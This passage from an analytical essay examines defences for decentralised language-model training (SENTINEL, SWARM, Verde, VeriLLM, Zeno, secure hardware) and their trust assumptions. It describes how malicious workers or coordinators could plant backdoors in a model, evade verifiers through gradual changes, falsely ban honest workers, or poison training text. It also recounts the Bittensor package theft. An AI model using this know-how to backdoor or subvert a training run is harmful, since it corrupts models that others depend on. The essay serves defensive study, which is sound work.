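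In SENTINEL's experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues reserved the first layer and the last two for honest workers, partly because an attacker there could plant a backdoor by tampering with the text or the labels. Ersoy and colleagues weakened that reason by planting a backdoor from the middle of the model. Reserving the first and last layers for honest workers is still useful for other reasons, but it doesn't rule out backdoors.

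SENTINEL's verifier nodes would probably not have detected this attack. The altered stage sent signals that it had actually computed, and its parameters changed gradually, so the running average could have adjusted to the change. The stage also had no honest replica whose signals would have differed.

If an attacker controlled only one of a stage's eight replicas, changing its own parameters would not change the other seven copies. To spread the change, the attacker would have to send false parameter gradients when the replicas average them. Robust aggregation could limit the influence of those gradients as long as most of the replicas were honest. It might not stop a slow attack, since Baruch and colleagues planted backdoors in image-classification experiments using small shifts and a minority of workers. But if attackers hold most of the stage, an aggregation rule that follows the majority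 will help them install the backdoor in every copy.

Defenders have an easier task when they can read what participants exchange. *Hail to the Thief* (2026) studies decentralised reinforcement learning in which participants share finished answers to mathematics and coding tasks. Malicious participants achieved attack success rates of up to 100% in as few as 50 training rounds. One proposed defence uses a model to check how probable the words of each answer are, and another uses a language model to judge the answer. Together they stopped every attack in the study except one that made correct answers needlessly long. Workers in the middle of a pipeline exchange only activations, so they have no answers to judge.

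## What do trusted coordinators do, and what if one is dishonest?

A *trusted coordinator* is any machine that a scheme assumes is honest, whether it carries signals, judges them, combines gradients or admits new workers. SENTINEL protects a training run from dishonest workers, but not from the machines that check them. An organiser using it has to supply quite a few trusted coordinators and some trusted workers.

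### What the organiser has to run

A fixed grid with 16 stages needs 15 verifier nodes to carry and check every signal. In the SWARM experiment, 32 trainer nodes did this work.

Dolatabadi and colleagues also require honest workers for the first layer and the last two, which together use 24 of the 128 workers in the main grid. Honest workers carry out the warm-up too, and after that the organiser keeps at least one reliable worker at every stage.

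In the earlier example with 40 stages, the organiser's 40 workers are 12.5% of the 320, but this figure doesn't account for the reserved layers. If the organiser runs all eight replicas of the first layer and the last two, it needs 24 workers there and one in each of the other 37 stages, which makes 61, or 19% of the total. If it supplies only 40 workers, it has to find 21 outsiders whose honesty it can vouch for to run the remaining replicas of the reserved layers.

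The warm-up also slows training. In the same example, the organiser's single pipeline processes text at about an eighth of the final speed, so if every step uses the same amount of text, 1,000 warm-up steps take as long as 8,000 later ones. In a run of 5,000 steps, the organiser would then spend two thirds of the time training alone. In a run of 30,000 steps, the longest that Dolatabadi and colleagues tested, the same warm-up would take about 22% of the time.

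Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that an organiser can easily afford the coordinators, because trainer nodes need no GPU. For a 4-billion-parameter model, they estimate that a worker costs $1.212 an hour at Amazon's cloud prices, while a trainer node costs $0.154 an hour because eight can share one rented machine.

These prices can be applied to the grid they used for a model of that size, with 22 stages of eight workers. The table assumes one trainer node for every four workers, as in the SWARM experiment:

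| Trusted machines | Number | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer nodes | 44 | $7 |
| Workers for the first layer and the last two | 24 | $29 |
| One worker at each of the other 19 stages | 19 | $23 |
| Total | 87 | $59 |

The whole network would cost about $220 an hour, of which the organiser would pay 27%. The trusted workers cost much more than the coordinators.

Rental prices also exclude the cost of moving data. In this model, the activation for one text contains about 3.1 million numbers, or 6 MB at two bytes each. With 96 texts per step, about 25 GB would pass through the coordinators at every step. In their SWARM experiment, Dolatabadi and colleagues compressed the signals to 4% of their original size. The same compression would reduce the 25 GB to about 1 GB.

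The SENTINEL paper also argues that the checks need no new machines, because trainer nodes already handle every signal in SWARM. It adds that the organiser would want to control the trainers even without SENTINEL, because an untrusted trainer could plant a backdoor or violate the privacy of the data. This is a good reason not to let strangers run the trainers, but it also shows how much damage a dishonest trainer could do.

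Dolatabadi and colleagues leave authentication to future work. If volunteers ran the trainers, authentication would not be enough, because it establishes who runs a machine but not whether that person is honest.

### One dishonest coordinator

The dishonest party could be the organiser, an employee, or an outsider who has broken into a coordinator. An organiser has little reason to ruin its own run, but it might want to avoid paying workers, read private data or plant a backdoor. An intruder might want to cause damage.

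A dishonest verifier node can ignore an accomplice's false activations or replace honest ones with its own. In a fixed grid it handles all eight rows, so it can corrupt every batch. A dishonest node after stage 1 could also switch off every later activation check by marking all eight rows as tainted at every step.

In SWARM, a dishonest trainer node handles only one batch in 32, but it can do disproportionate harm. At every stage, it could split its four batches per update among four workers and send hugely inflated activation gradients with them. Each of these workers would honestly compute a parameter gradient from false inputs, and the inflated batch would outweigh the fifteen or so good ones.

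When the eight replicas then combine their gradients, half are false, even though every worker is honest. By the earlier symmetry argument, no rule that relies only on the gradients can cope with this. Limiting the length of each gradient, a common precaution, would not correct its direction.

A dishonest coordinator can also ban honest workers, which is harder for others to notice. The coordinator holds the running averages and the thresholds, so a banned worker cannot check whether the ban was justified. The design also hides flags from workers, so an honest worker cannot tell when it has been flagged. An organiser that pays for contributions might ban honest workers to avoid paying them.

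A coordinator's normal job includes replacing the activation gradients in tainted batches. A dishonest trainer could send zeros for every text on a particular topic, so that the model learns nothing from those texts.

A trainer can plant a backdoor without falsifying any signals. In the SWARM experiment, each trainer supplied its own part of the training text, so one dishonest trainer could write about 3% of the text. The workers would process that text correctly, and if it produced unusual signals, only the dishonest trainer could flag them.

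Trainer nodes can read the text they supply. This is harmless when the text comes from public web pages, as in the published experiments, but not when it consists of medical records. A verifier node in the middle of a fixed grid receives only activations and their gradients, though an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of the text from these. The verifier node also has access to a stage's inputs and outputs, which would help someone train a copy of that stage.

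Finally, a coordinator can stop forwarding signals. In a fixed grid, one verifier node that does this interrupts all eight rows. In SWARM, the other 31 trainers could continue, but the organiser may lose several at once. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran all 32 on four rented machines, so losing one machine would have removed a quarter of them. Anyone who took over the organiser's cloud account could have stopped the run.

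A trusted organiser is one way to give a training run an off switch, which can be valuable if the model turns out to be dangerous. Long's term for the lack of an off switch is the "No-Off Problem".

### One false reporter in SWARM

In the published pseudo-code for the SWARM version, a trainer that finds a signal suspicious looks up the worker's violation count in the shared directory, adds one and stores the new number. If the number is over the limit, the trainer also stores an entry marking the worker as banned. Neither entry includes the suspicious signal, the measured distance or the trainer's signature.

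As written, the pseudo-code lets one dishonest trainer ban any worker, provided the other trainers obey the ban entries. The trainer can write the ban entry directly or report the worker six times, since the pseudo-code bans a worker after more than five reports. The experiment had 104 workers outside the reserved stages, so 624 false reports would remove them all.

A dishonest trainer could attract less notice by banning only two honest workers at each of the thirteen open stages. If three of a stage's eight workers were malicious, they would then make up half of the remaining six. The trainer could also protect an accomplice by resetting the accomplice's count to zero whenever other trainers reported it.

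Even honest trainers can make the violation count wrong. If two of them read a count of 2 at the same moment and each adds a violation, both store 3 when the total should be 4.

Malicious workers might also be able to change the counts, because they use the same shared directory and the pseudo-code doesn't restrict who may change an entry. The actual software may well restrict this, since the pseudo-code is a sketch that also leaves out the backward pass. These attacks are inferred from the pseudo-code, and Dolatabadi and colleagues did not include dishonest trainers in their experiments.

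### The Bittensor theft of July 2024

Coordinators and workers must also trust the software they run. One well-documented failure happened on Bittensor, a network that pays participants in its own currency, TAO, for contributing to AI projects. Participants install a Python package from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the standard public source for Python packages.

*Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), by Manifold, a company active on the network, reports that on 22 May 2024 an attacker used leaked publishing credentials to upload a false version 6.12.2 of the package before the official release. The attacker had changed only one file, which handled users' wallets. Whenever the software opened a wallet's keys, the new code sent a copy of them to a web address very similar to that of the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind Bittensor.

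The foundation released the genuine version 6.12.2 that evening. Its release script produced an error, and Manifold suggests the staff may have missed it because a network upgrade was taking so long. There were no automated checks before the release.

The attacker waited 41 days before using the keys. On 2 July, they stole around 32,000 TAO, then worth about $8 million. According to the foundation's account in The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*, the theft began at 7:06 pm, the foundation noticed unusual transfers twenty minutes later, and at 7:41 it put the network into a "safe mode" that halted all transactions.

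Manifold and a partner had already closed a service for moving TAO to another blockchain. The attacker had moved 3,000 TAO before the closure, then sent another 10,000 without realising the service had stopped, so the 10,000 were trapped.

The attacker wanted money and did not interfere with any training. But the false package ran on participants' machines, so its code could probably also have changed what those machines computed or reported. An honest majority offers no protection against this, because if all the honest participants install the same false update, their machines can all misbehave together.

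### Does a trusted centre defeat the purpose?

The foundation probably limited the losses by halting the network, but doing so also showed how much control it had. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Bittensor wallets drained* contrasted the unilateral halt with the project's claim that "no single entity is a sole authority".

The same objection applies to SENTINEL. An organiser that controls every signal can exclude participants, shape the model and end the run, and many people want decentralised training so that nobody has these powers. A trusted centre is also an attractive target. TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search* reports that Bittensor's founder later acknowledged that the foundation still ran key nodes, and describes this as a vulnerability, especially as governments and large institutions take notice of the network.

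How serious the objection is depends on why people want to decentralise. Dolatabadi and colleagues emphasise the cost of training large models and the many consumer GPUs that stand idle. A trusted organiser can still use those GPUs, and in the 22-stage example outsiders would supply about three quarters of the workers. But someone who wants a model that no company controls would have to trust this organiser almost as much as they would have to trust a company that trains in its own data centre.

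One argument for SENTINEL is that a few machines people can inspect are easier to trust than every stranger who joins. In the 22-stage example, the number of trusted machines falls from 220 to 87, but the risk is more concentrated, because breaking into one coordinator can do as much harm as taking over half a stage. The argument therefore depends more on inspection than on the smaller number of machines. The published version of SENTINEL gives outsiders no way to check a coordinator's decisions, so an organiser would have to add one. Some other schemes do without a trusted coordinator, so trusting the organiser is not the only alternative to trusting everyone.

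### Signed messages

Suppose each worker signs its output, together with the batch number and a hash of the input it received. The next worker can then confirm that the output came from the previous stage, so a coordinator can't change it unnoticed on the way. A coordinator also can't falsely accuse a worker of sending zeros, because it would need zeros with that worker's signature. Without the hash, a coordinator could give the worker a meaningless input and present the signed output as evidence of cheating.

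SENTINEL's replacement gradients don't fit this arrangement because no worker has signed them. The coordinator would have to sign them and label them as replacements. Workers would then know that something had gone wrong with the batch, which the current design hides.

Signatures would be especially useful for violation reports in SWARM. If a ban required signed reports from five different trainers, one dishonest trainer could no longer ban anyone alone. This need not slow detection much, because the sixteen or so batches that a worker handles between updates come from about thirteen different trainers. A worker that always misbehaves could still receive five reports before the next update.

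A coordinator that signs everything can still read the data, withhold messages or supply poisoned text. Signatures also give little protection if an attacker controls the process that produces them. In December 2024, attackers put malicious code into official releases of Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition. According to PyPI (2024), they first compromised the project's automated build process and later used a publishing token. A signature added by that build process would have certified the attackers' code. PyPI found no flaw in its own service, so the failure lay entirely in the project's release process, which users had good reason to trust.

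### Public logs

A coordinator could publish a hash of every signal it carries, along with the measured distances, thresholds, flags and bans. In the SWARM experiment, the 32-byte hashes would take up about 130 KB per update. If a worker disputed a ban, the coordinator would have to produce signals that matched the hashes, and an auditor could repeat the calculation.

The auditor would also need the signals from about the last 100 steps, because the running average and the thresholds depend on them. Someone would have to store those signals for that long, and showing them to an auditor might reveal private text. Publishing the thresholds would also let attackers see how far they could deviate without being caught, although a delay would make the thresholds less useful to them.

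A log reveals misconduct only after it has happened. The organiser can then readmit a worker or return to an earlier copy of the model, but it can't undo a leak of private data. The log also has to contain the right evidence. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes an open training network that publishes its code and shows its training metrics live. This would help outsiders notice a sudden change in performance, but it doesn't prove that the operator's machines run the published code. In the Bittensor case, anyone could have compared the false package with the public source code, but the theft happened before anyone raised the alarm.

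Logs can also help settle disputes about who used a power. Index.vn reports that Covenant AI, a team that had been building on Bittensor, accused the network's founder of suspending its payments. He denied this and said he had no authority to suspend them. A public record of who signed each order would make such claims easier to check.

### Several independent coordinators

An organiser can also divide a coordinator's power among several machines. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) replaces the trusted server that combines gradients with a group of servers, fewer than a third of which may be malicious. A group of four can therefore tolerate one dishonest server. The method still limits the number of malicious workers, and in the paper's example three of the seven workers are malicious.

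Its method is for data parallelism, but an organiser could apply the same idea to SENTINEL by having three coordinators judge each signal and vote on bans. If each coordinator independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that dishonest coordinators hold a majority is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single coordinator. At the prices above, three trainer nodes cost $0.46 an hour, which is still much less than one worker. However, the network has to carry more copies of each signal.

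Adding coordinators weakens privacy because each one sees the data. In the same example, the chance that at least one dishonest coordinator can read it rises from 5% to 14%.

The benefit also disappears if the coordinators aren't independent. According to Bittensor's developer documentation, three developers have operational control of its blockchain, and any two of them can approve a change. One dishonest developer can't act alone, but the Opentensor Foundation appointed all three. Coordinators with separate owners may still not be independent if they rely on the same software. Three otherwise unconnected coordinators could all have installed the false Bittensor package, because it appeared under the official name.

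## Can a scheme do without an honest majority or a trusted coordinator?

Honest workers must outnumber malicious ones when the workers' reports are the only evidence. An organiser with other evidence, such as a repeat of the same calculation or a test on trusted data, can relax that requirement. Most ways of getting such evidence still depend on a trusted machine or an honest group.

### Doing the work twice

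Lu and colleagues propose having each stage check the previous stage's work. Stage 5, for example, holds its own layers and a copy of stage 4's. Stage 4 sends stage 5 both its input activation and its output activation. Stage 5 runs the copied layers on the input and starts its own work only if the result matches the output stage 4 sent.

Stage 4 could get round this by making up an input and processing it correctly. Stage 3 therefore also sends its output directly to stage 5, which can then confirm that stage 4 used the right input. The backward pass uses the same checks in the opposite direction.

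When stage 5 raises an alert, stage 3, stage 4 or stage 5 itself may be at fault. Lu and colleagues route the signals through a central server so that stage 3 can't send different outputs to its two recipients. The fault must then lie with stage 4 or stage 5, so the server skips both for that step and passes stage 3's output to stage 6. Skipping stages this way is based on stochastic depth, a training technique that deliberately skips layers.

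This check catches every attack only if the attacker controls one stage at a time, although *Position* calls it a "100% detection strategy". Suppose stages 4 and 5 are both malicious. Stage 4 sends zeros, and stage 5 raises no alert and processes them correctly. Stage 6 checks stage 5's work against the zeros that stage 4 sent and finds nothing wrong. A single malicious stage can also raise a false alarm about an honest stage at every step. The server can't tell which of the two is lying, so it keeps skipping both, and the honest stage's layers stop learning.

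The method doesn't need an honest majority at each stage, which is useful for organisers who can run only one pipeline. It does need honest first and last stages and a central server that nobody can attack.

Lu and colleagues tested the defence by fine-tuning models of up to 7 billion parameters while an attacker reversed the signs of one stage's activations in half of the training steps. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the largest model, on abstracts of scientific papers, perplexity was 818 under attack without the defence, 28 under attack with it, and 59 with no attack. The defended model had lower perplexity than the unattacked one in all eight of their comparisons. They suspect that skipping stages reduced overfitting. The models were more prone to it because dropout, a standard protection, had been switched off to keep the copied layers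 identical. The defence prevented collapse in these tests, but the unattacked models are too weak a baseline to show how much it reduces quality.

Dolatabadi and colleagues point out that about half the network's resources go to verification, because every stage repeats its neighbour's work. Each worker also has to hold twice as many layers, which may be a tighter limit on consumer hardware than the extra computing.

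In a grid with eight replicas per stage, the organiser could instead send each batch to two workers at the same stage and compare their answers. If 25% of workers are malicious and the pairs are random, about 6% of pairs in a large network consist of two attackers. In a stage of eight with exactly two attackers, 1 in 28 possible pairs does. A batch needs a pair at each of sixteen stages, so if every stage has two attackers, 44% of batches would meet at least one pair of attackers in the forward pass.

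Colluders can safely exploit this only if they recognise each other. If the network hides the pairing until both workers have answered, an attacker who cheats in that stage has an honest partner six times out of seven. Someone still has to draw the pairs in secret, and someone has to settle disagreements, because two different answers don't show which worker is lying.

Repeating only a sample of the work takes much less computation. Suppose a checker repeats a random 5% of batches. Under SWARM's routing a worker handles about sixteen batches per update, so one that falsifies everything has a 44% chance of getting through one update unchecked, but only a 9% chance of getting through three. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling because some attacks can damage training within a few iterations. That objection is strong, though less so if the organiser can restore an earlier copy of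 the model. Sampling also takes longer to catch occasional cheating. A worker that falsifies one batch in a hundred would go undetected for about 125 updates on average.

### One honest verifier

Repetition can give a stronger guarantee if disagreements can be settled with little computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a scheme in which a client gives the same training job to several providers and gets the correct result as long as at least one of them is honest. The scheme is a form of what cryptographers call *refereed delegation*. A referee with little computing power finds the first point at which two providers' calculations diverge and checks only that point.

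Suppose two providers each train a model for 8,000 steps and report different final models. Each saved a copy of the model every 400 steps during training and computed its hash. They send these 20 hashes to the referee, who finds the first that differs, say at step 2,800. Both providers then rerun the 400 steps from step 2,400, saving a copy every 20 steps, and send the new hashes. They repeat this over the 20 steps before the first new mismatch, hashing the model after every step, to find the exact step where they diverged. Each provider has rerun 420 steps, about 5% of the job, and so far the referee has only compared hashes.

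A whole training step may still be too much for the referee, so the providers divide it into basic operations, such as single matrix multiplications, and record hashes of what goes into and comes out of each one. The referee takes the first operation on which their records differ:

- If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee checks the model's specification.
- If they disagree about an input, they have to prove where it came from.
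- If they agree about the inputs but not the output, the referee performs that one operation.

Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The hash of each saved model also covers the records of the step that produced it, so a provider can't switch to different records halfway through.

The scheme needs only one honest provider, not a majority, because the referee's calculation provides extra evidence. If 25% of providers are malicious and the client picks three at random, there is a 1.6% chance that all three are malicious. A majority vote among the same three would fail if at least two were malicious, which has a 15.6% chance. The scheme can work even when most providers are malicious. If 60% are malicious, ten random providers include at least one honest one 99.4% of the time, though the client then pays for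 the job ten times.

These figures assume that providers fail independently. Arun and colleagues warn against relying on providers that share a data centre or might collude. If all the chosen providers are malicious and return the same false model, the client accepts it without a dispute. If they return different false models, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that one.

The scheme also needs a referee everyone can trust. A client who buys a training job can act as referee, but participants in a shared run would have to trust whoever took that role. Gensyn's *Verde*, the company's announcement of the scheme, suggests using a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) or a jury of verifiers. A smart contract relies on most of the blockchain's nodes being honest, and a jury that votes relies on most of its members being honest. Either way, the scheme still needs an honest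 majority, but among the referees instead of the workers. This is probably an improvement, since a large blockchain has many more nodes than a pipeline stage has workers. Arun and colleagues have not built the smart-contract version, which would be awkward to build because Ethereum's virtual machine has no native support for the fractional arithmetic that neural networks use.

### Why the answers must match exactly

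Hashes show only whether two results are identical. If one number among billions differs in its last digit, the hashes won't match, and two honest providers will end up in a dispute.

Honest computers do differ like this, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different GPUs split up long sums differently, so they round at different points.

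Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that makes the GPU do operations in a fixed order. In a matrix multiplication, the GPU can calculate the entries of the result in any order, but it must add up the terms within each entry in sequence. This reduces how much work the GPU can do in parallel, which slows training. Training a language model with a billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and 374% longer on the much smaller T4. Two providers doing the same training run with RepOps would therefore use about 3.3 times as much GPU time in total as one ordinary run on A100s, and 9.5 times as much on T4s.

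The real overhead is probably higher, because RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers, while most training uses 16-bit numbers to save memory and time. Arun and colleagues also discuss an earlier method that calculates with extra precision and records how borderline values were rounded. It slows training by only 20% to 40%, but it produces 18 MB of rounding records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and doesn't guarantee a match.

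RepOps guarantees identical results only when each provider uses a single GPU. Arun and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work, so Verde can't yet check a pipeline. In a network like SWARM, a provider repeating the work would also need to know which batches reached each worker, which replicas took part in each round of averaging, and in what order they added their gradients.

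### Finding out too late

Verde suits a client who can wait for the job to finish and reject a bad result. In a shared run, however, every honest worker builds on the false result until someone disputes it. Dolatabadi and colleagues study attacks that can ruin a model within a few steps, and they consider checks on saved copies of the model ineffective against them. In their tests, SENTINEL took six or seven steps on average to ban workers that sent constant or random activations.

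Restoring an earlier copy repairs the model but discards all the work done since that copy was saved. If the network takes 100 steps to detect a false result, one attacker can waste 100 steps of work. Three attackers at each of sixteen stages, 48 in all, could take turns and waste 4,800 steps, nearly as many as SENTINEL's main experiments ran in total. Each attacker would lose only one identity. Late detection is therefore much less of a problem when new identities are expensive, or when the network checks finished work often enough to keep each setback short.

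### Checkers who stop checking

The *one-honest-verifier assumption* requires a verifier who is honest and also runs the checks. A verifier who would never lie for gain might still skip them because they aren't worth the electricity.

Suppose a verifier receives the same fee whether or not it checks. Let $c$ be the cost of a check, $p$ the probability that the work is false and $R$ the reward for finding an error. Checking pays only if

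$$pR > c$$

If a check costs \$1 and one job in a thousand is false, the reward for catching a false job has to exceed \$1,000. As the system gets better at deterring cheating, the share of false jobs, $p$, falls and verifiers have less reason to check. If they stop, cheating becomes profitable again. The organiser can plant errors to keep $p$ from falling too far, or fine verifiers who miss something, but fines work only if someone else is also checking. Arun and colleagues list how to pay providers, including for their part in disputes, among the practical problems still to solve.

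Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *VeriLLM* for inference, the use of a finished model to produce text. They also assume that at least one verifier per job is honest and online. Several verifiers repeat a worker's calculation, and each publishes a hash of its result before it receives the worker's result. The network then chooses at random which numbers each verifier must reveal. A verifier that did no work can't reveal numbers that match both its hash and the worker's result. Verifiers also receive their tasks in the same format as ordinary work, so they can't easily tell when they are checking.

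Checking inference takes about 1% of the original compute, according to Wang and colleagues. A model writes text one word piece at a time, but a verifier can process the finished text in one pass. Checking training doesn't reduce compute in this way, because the original worker already processes the whole text in one pass.

VeriLLM accepts small numerical differences, so it doesn't need RepOps, but its ordinary voting procedure depends on an honest majority. If at least half of the chosen verifiers approve the worker's result, the network accepts it and punishes verifiers whose numbers don't match the worker's. If malicious verifiers approve a wrong result, a lone honest verifier would therefore be punished. Wang and colleagues rely on a cryptographic proof of the error to protect such a verifier, but in their listed voting rules they mention that proof only for undecided votes. Such proofs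 require a lot of computation. In practice, the scheme needs little computation when most of the chosen verifiers are honest, but it needs the proof when only one is.

Verde needs only one honest provider. Wang and colleagues group it with schemes that "implicitly assume honest majority participation", which is wrong about its providers but may be true of its referee.

### Random validators without a server

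Gorbunov and colleagues do without a trusted referee by letting every participant check accusations. Their method is for data parallelism and assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious and that the same ones are malicious throughout.

After each step, the participants jointly generate a random number that no one can predict or control. They use it to select a few *validators* and one participant for each to check. The participants have already published hashes of their gradients, so it's too late for an attacker to switch to an honest gradient. Each validator recalculates its target's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own.

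If a validator reports an error, all the other participants repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published hash. They ban the target if the accusation is true and the validator if it is false. The hashes match only if the results are identical, so participants with different GPUs would need something like RepOps here too.

The participants also have to check each other's centred clipping, which is finished when the pulls from all the gradients cancel out. To confirm this without exchanging the full gradients again, they choose a random direction, and each publishes one number, the strength of its gradient's pull in that direction. If the numbers don't add up to zero, someone has lied, and recalculation shows which participant it was.

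Some offences, such as refusing to send data to one particular participant, leave no evidence. For these, any participant can have another removed, but must leave too. If seven of sixteen participants are malicious and one of them uses this rule to remove an honest participant, six of the remaining fourteen are malicious. The malicious share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%, so a minority can't use the rule to become a majority.

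Gorbunov and colleagues tested the method on image classification with seven of sixteen participants malicious. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. With one validator per step, an attacker will probably avoid a ban for a while, since the validator may also be malicious or may check someone else. If the validator and the participant it checks are drawn uniformly at random, banning all seven attackers takes about 37 steps on average. In the experiments, all seven were usually banned within 150 steps.

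One validator was enough against every attack except the one by Baruch and colleagues, which hides small shifts within normal variation. Stopping that attack took two validators, which used an eighth of the network's computing power. With that many validators, accuracy recovered after every attack tested, while the other defences failed against most of them. Without attackers, the same strength of clipping reduced final accuracy by only 0.6%.

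They also trained a small language model, ALBERT-large, with 7 of 16 machines malicious and then with 31 of 64. Training recovered from the attacks they tried, and in the smaller setup the clipping added less than 4% to the time per step, even during an attack. They did not test the attack by Baruch and colleagues, the most troublesome in the image experiments, on the language model because it was hard to run efficiently on separate machines.

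An organiser might adapt the random checks to a pipeline, because the replicas of a stage hold the same parameters. One replica could recalculate another's activation from the same input, signed by the previous stage. The check would cover only that calculation, so it wouldn't count an error made earlier in the pipeline against an honest worker. With eight replicas per stage, using one as a validator would take an eighth of the computing power. The stage would still need an honest majority for the averaging, and no one has published a test of this arrangement.

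### Letting new participants in

The basic method starts with a list of participants that can only get shorter. Gorbunov and colleagues add an admission rule for networks that anyone can join, meant to stop Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many participants.

A newcomer computes gradients on public data and publishes their signed hashes, but the other participants leave its gradients out of the average. Randomly chosen validators check some of these gradients. After $T$ approved checks, the newcomer becomes trusted, and its gradients are included in the average. It has to keep publishing hashes, and the others ban it after a single missing or incorrect one. The number of newcomers on probation can't exceed half the number of trusted participants, and any other newcomers wait in a queue.

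The rule makes pretending to be several participants unprofitable. Suppose an attacker has one GPU and uses it for identity A in a fraction $p$ of the steps and for identity B in the rest. Each identity passes a check only if the attacker did its work at that step, so the expected number of trusted identities is

$$p^T + (1-p)^T$$

If the attacker splits its time equally and $T$ is 10, the expected number is about 0.002. If it uses the GPU for only one identity, the expected number is 1. An attacker's influence is therefore roughly proportional to its computing power, however many identities it uses.

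The match isn't exact. A malicious participant can approve an accomplice without checking anything and use the time it saves to support another identity. A banned attacker can also come back under a new name and go through probation again. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest making probation long enough for the model to recover and progress between attacks. In their experiments, 10% of the training time was more than three times as long as the slowest recovery.

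Gorbunov and colleagues call the rule a heuristic, and their proofs of convergence don't cover it. The rule also limits only the influence an attacker gets per GPU, so it doesn't protect against someone who controls more than half of the network's computing power.

### Testing gradients on trusted data

An organiser who holds some reliable data can judge a gradient by its effect, regardless of how many workers support it. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta used this idea in *Zeno* (2019). For each gradient $g$, the server takes a trial step of size $\eta$ from the current parameters $\theta$ and calculates

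$$L_{\text{ref}}(\theta) - L_{\text{ref}}(\theta - \eta g) - \rho\lVert g \rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss on the trusted data. The score is high if the step reduces the loss, and the last term penalises very large gradients. The server averages the gradients with the highest scores. If five of eight workers send reversed gradients, the loss rises in those five trials, and the three honest gradients win. The server does have to keep few enough gradients to leave out the attackers, so it needs a cautious estimate of how many there are.

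*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2021) avoids the separate trials. The server computes one gradient from its own data and compares its direction with that of every worker's gradient. It gives no weight to gradients that point the opposite way and rescales the others to the length of its own, so no worker can gain influence by sending a huge gradient.

A small amount of trusted data can help when most workers are dishonest. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) shows that even when most of the data is malicious, one can learn a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. Suppose at least three of eight workers are honest and their gradients agree closely. The attackers can form another group of three that agree among themselves, but eight workers can't contain three separate groups of three. The organiser therefore has at most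 two distinct groups to choose between, and a small trusted sample can be enough to decide.

The choice of reference data matters because a gradient can reduce the loss on ordinary text while adding a backdoor whose trigger is missing from that data. Whoever holds the data and calculates the scores becomes a trusted coordinator. If the training text is public, several participants could each hold separate reference data and compare verdicts, which would make one dishonest judge less dangerous.

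A pipeline makes these methods harder to use, because scoring gradients at one stage requires honest workers at all the others. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest keeping a trusted worker at every stage, and these workers could fill that role. In the main SENTINEL grid, Zeno's trials would require 128 extra forward passes through this trusted pipeline per update, one for each worker's gradient. A forward pass takes roughly a third of the computing for a training batch, so the trials would take nearly three times as much computing as the sixteen or so batches the pipeline would normally process. FLTrust would need much less computing, since the trusted pipeline could produce a reference gradient for every stage at once.

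Even then, malicious majorities at every stage could corrupt almost every batch. The reference data would keep bad gradients from damaging the model, but the organiser would be training almost alone.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor also uses a key from the manufacturer to sign a statement of which program it is running, called an *attestation*.

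In decentralised training, this could cover much more than the other methods. A worker could show that it runs the official training program, and a coordinator could show the same about its own software. Protected memory would also make it harder to read the training data. No one would have to repeat calculations, and the scheme wouldn't need a majority of owners to be honest.

The participants would instead have to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of every machine. According to Wang and colleagues, the weaknesses of this approach include reliance on proprietary hardware, the difficulty of auditing a mixture of different systems, and leaks through side channels such as the timing of memory access.

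Physical security is an awkward assumption in decentralised training because the possible attacker owns the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached a device costing less than \$1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD systems. An attacker can use such a key to make an ordinary machine look like a protected one. Locks and staff can guard against this in a data centre, but not in a network of machines owned by strangers.

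The hardware is also a poor match for the people decentralised training is meant to include. Nvidia offers this protection on data-centre GPUs such as the H100, but not on its consumer GeForce cards. For now, secure hardware is more promising for coordinators than for workers, because coordinators are few and can be kept in a guarded building.

### Cryptographic proofs

A worker could also send a mathematical proof that its output follows from a given input and program. The recipient can check the proof quickly, without repeating the calculation or trusting the worker. This would be close to ideal if the proofs weren't so slow to produce.

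In February 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original calculation. They cite proving times of more than a minute for a single forward pass of a model with 125 million parameters, and about 15 minutes for one training step of a small network. At that rate, proving 5,000 steps would take about 52 days.

The methods are improving. In September 2025, Wang and colleagues cited a system whose proofs were 54 to 158 times faster, but they still described proofs for large language models as prohibitively slow, often taking hours for each use of the model. If proofs of training now need a hundredth of the computation that Arun and colleagues estimated, they still need a hundred times as much as the training itself. An organiser would use less computation by repeating every calculation ten times. Proofs may become practical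 sooner for settling rare disputes, where the network needs to prove only one operation.

Some methods need less computation but provide evidence instead of proof. In *Proof-of-Learning*, a worker saves copies of the model during training, and a verifier repeats the sections with the largest changes, on the assumption that honest training changes the model gradually. *Proof-of-Training-Data* tests whether each saved copy has partly memorised the text the worker claims to have just used. Arun and colleagues point out that neither method has a rigorous guarantee and that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks. They think these methods may be suitable only for low-value jobs.

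Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation, so it wouldn't prevent snooping or poisoned training text.

### Assumptions, costs and remaining risks

The costs below are relative to ordinary training, except for VeriLLM, where they are relative to inference.

| Approach | What it assumes | Extra cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
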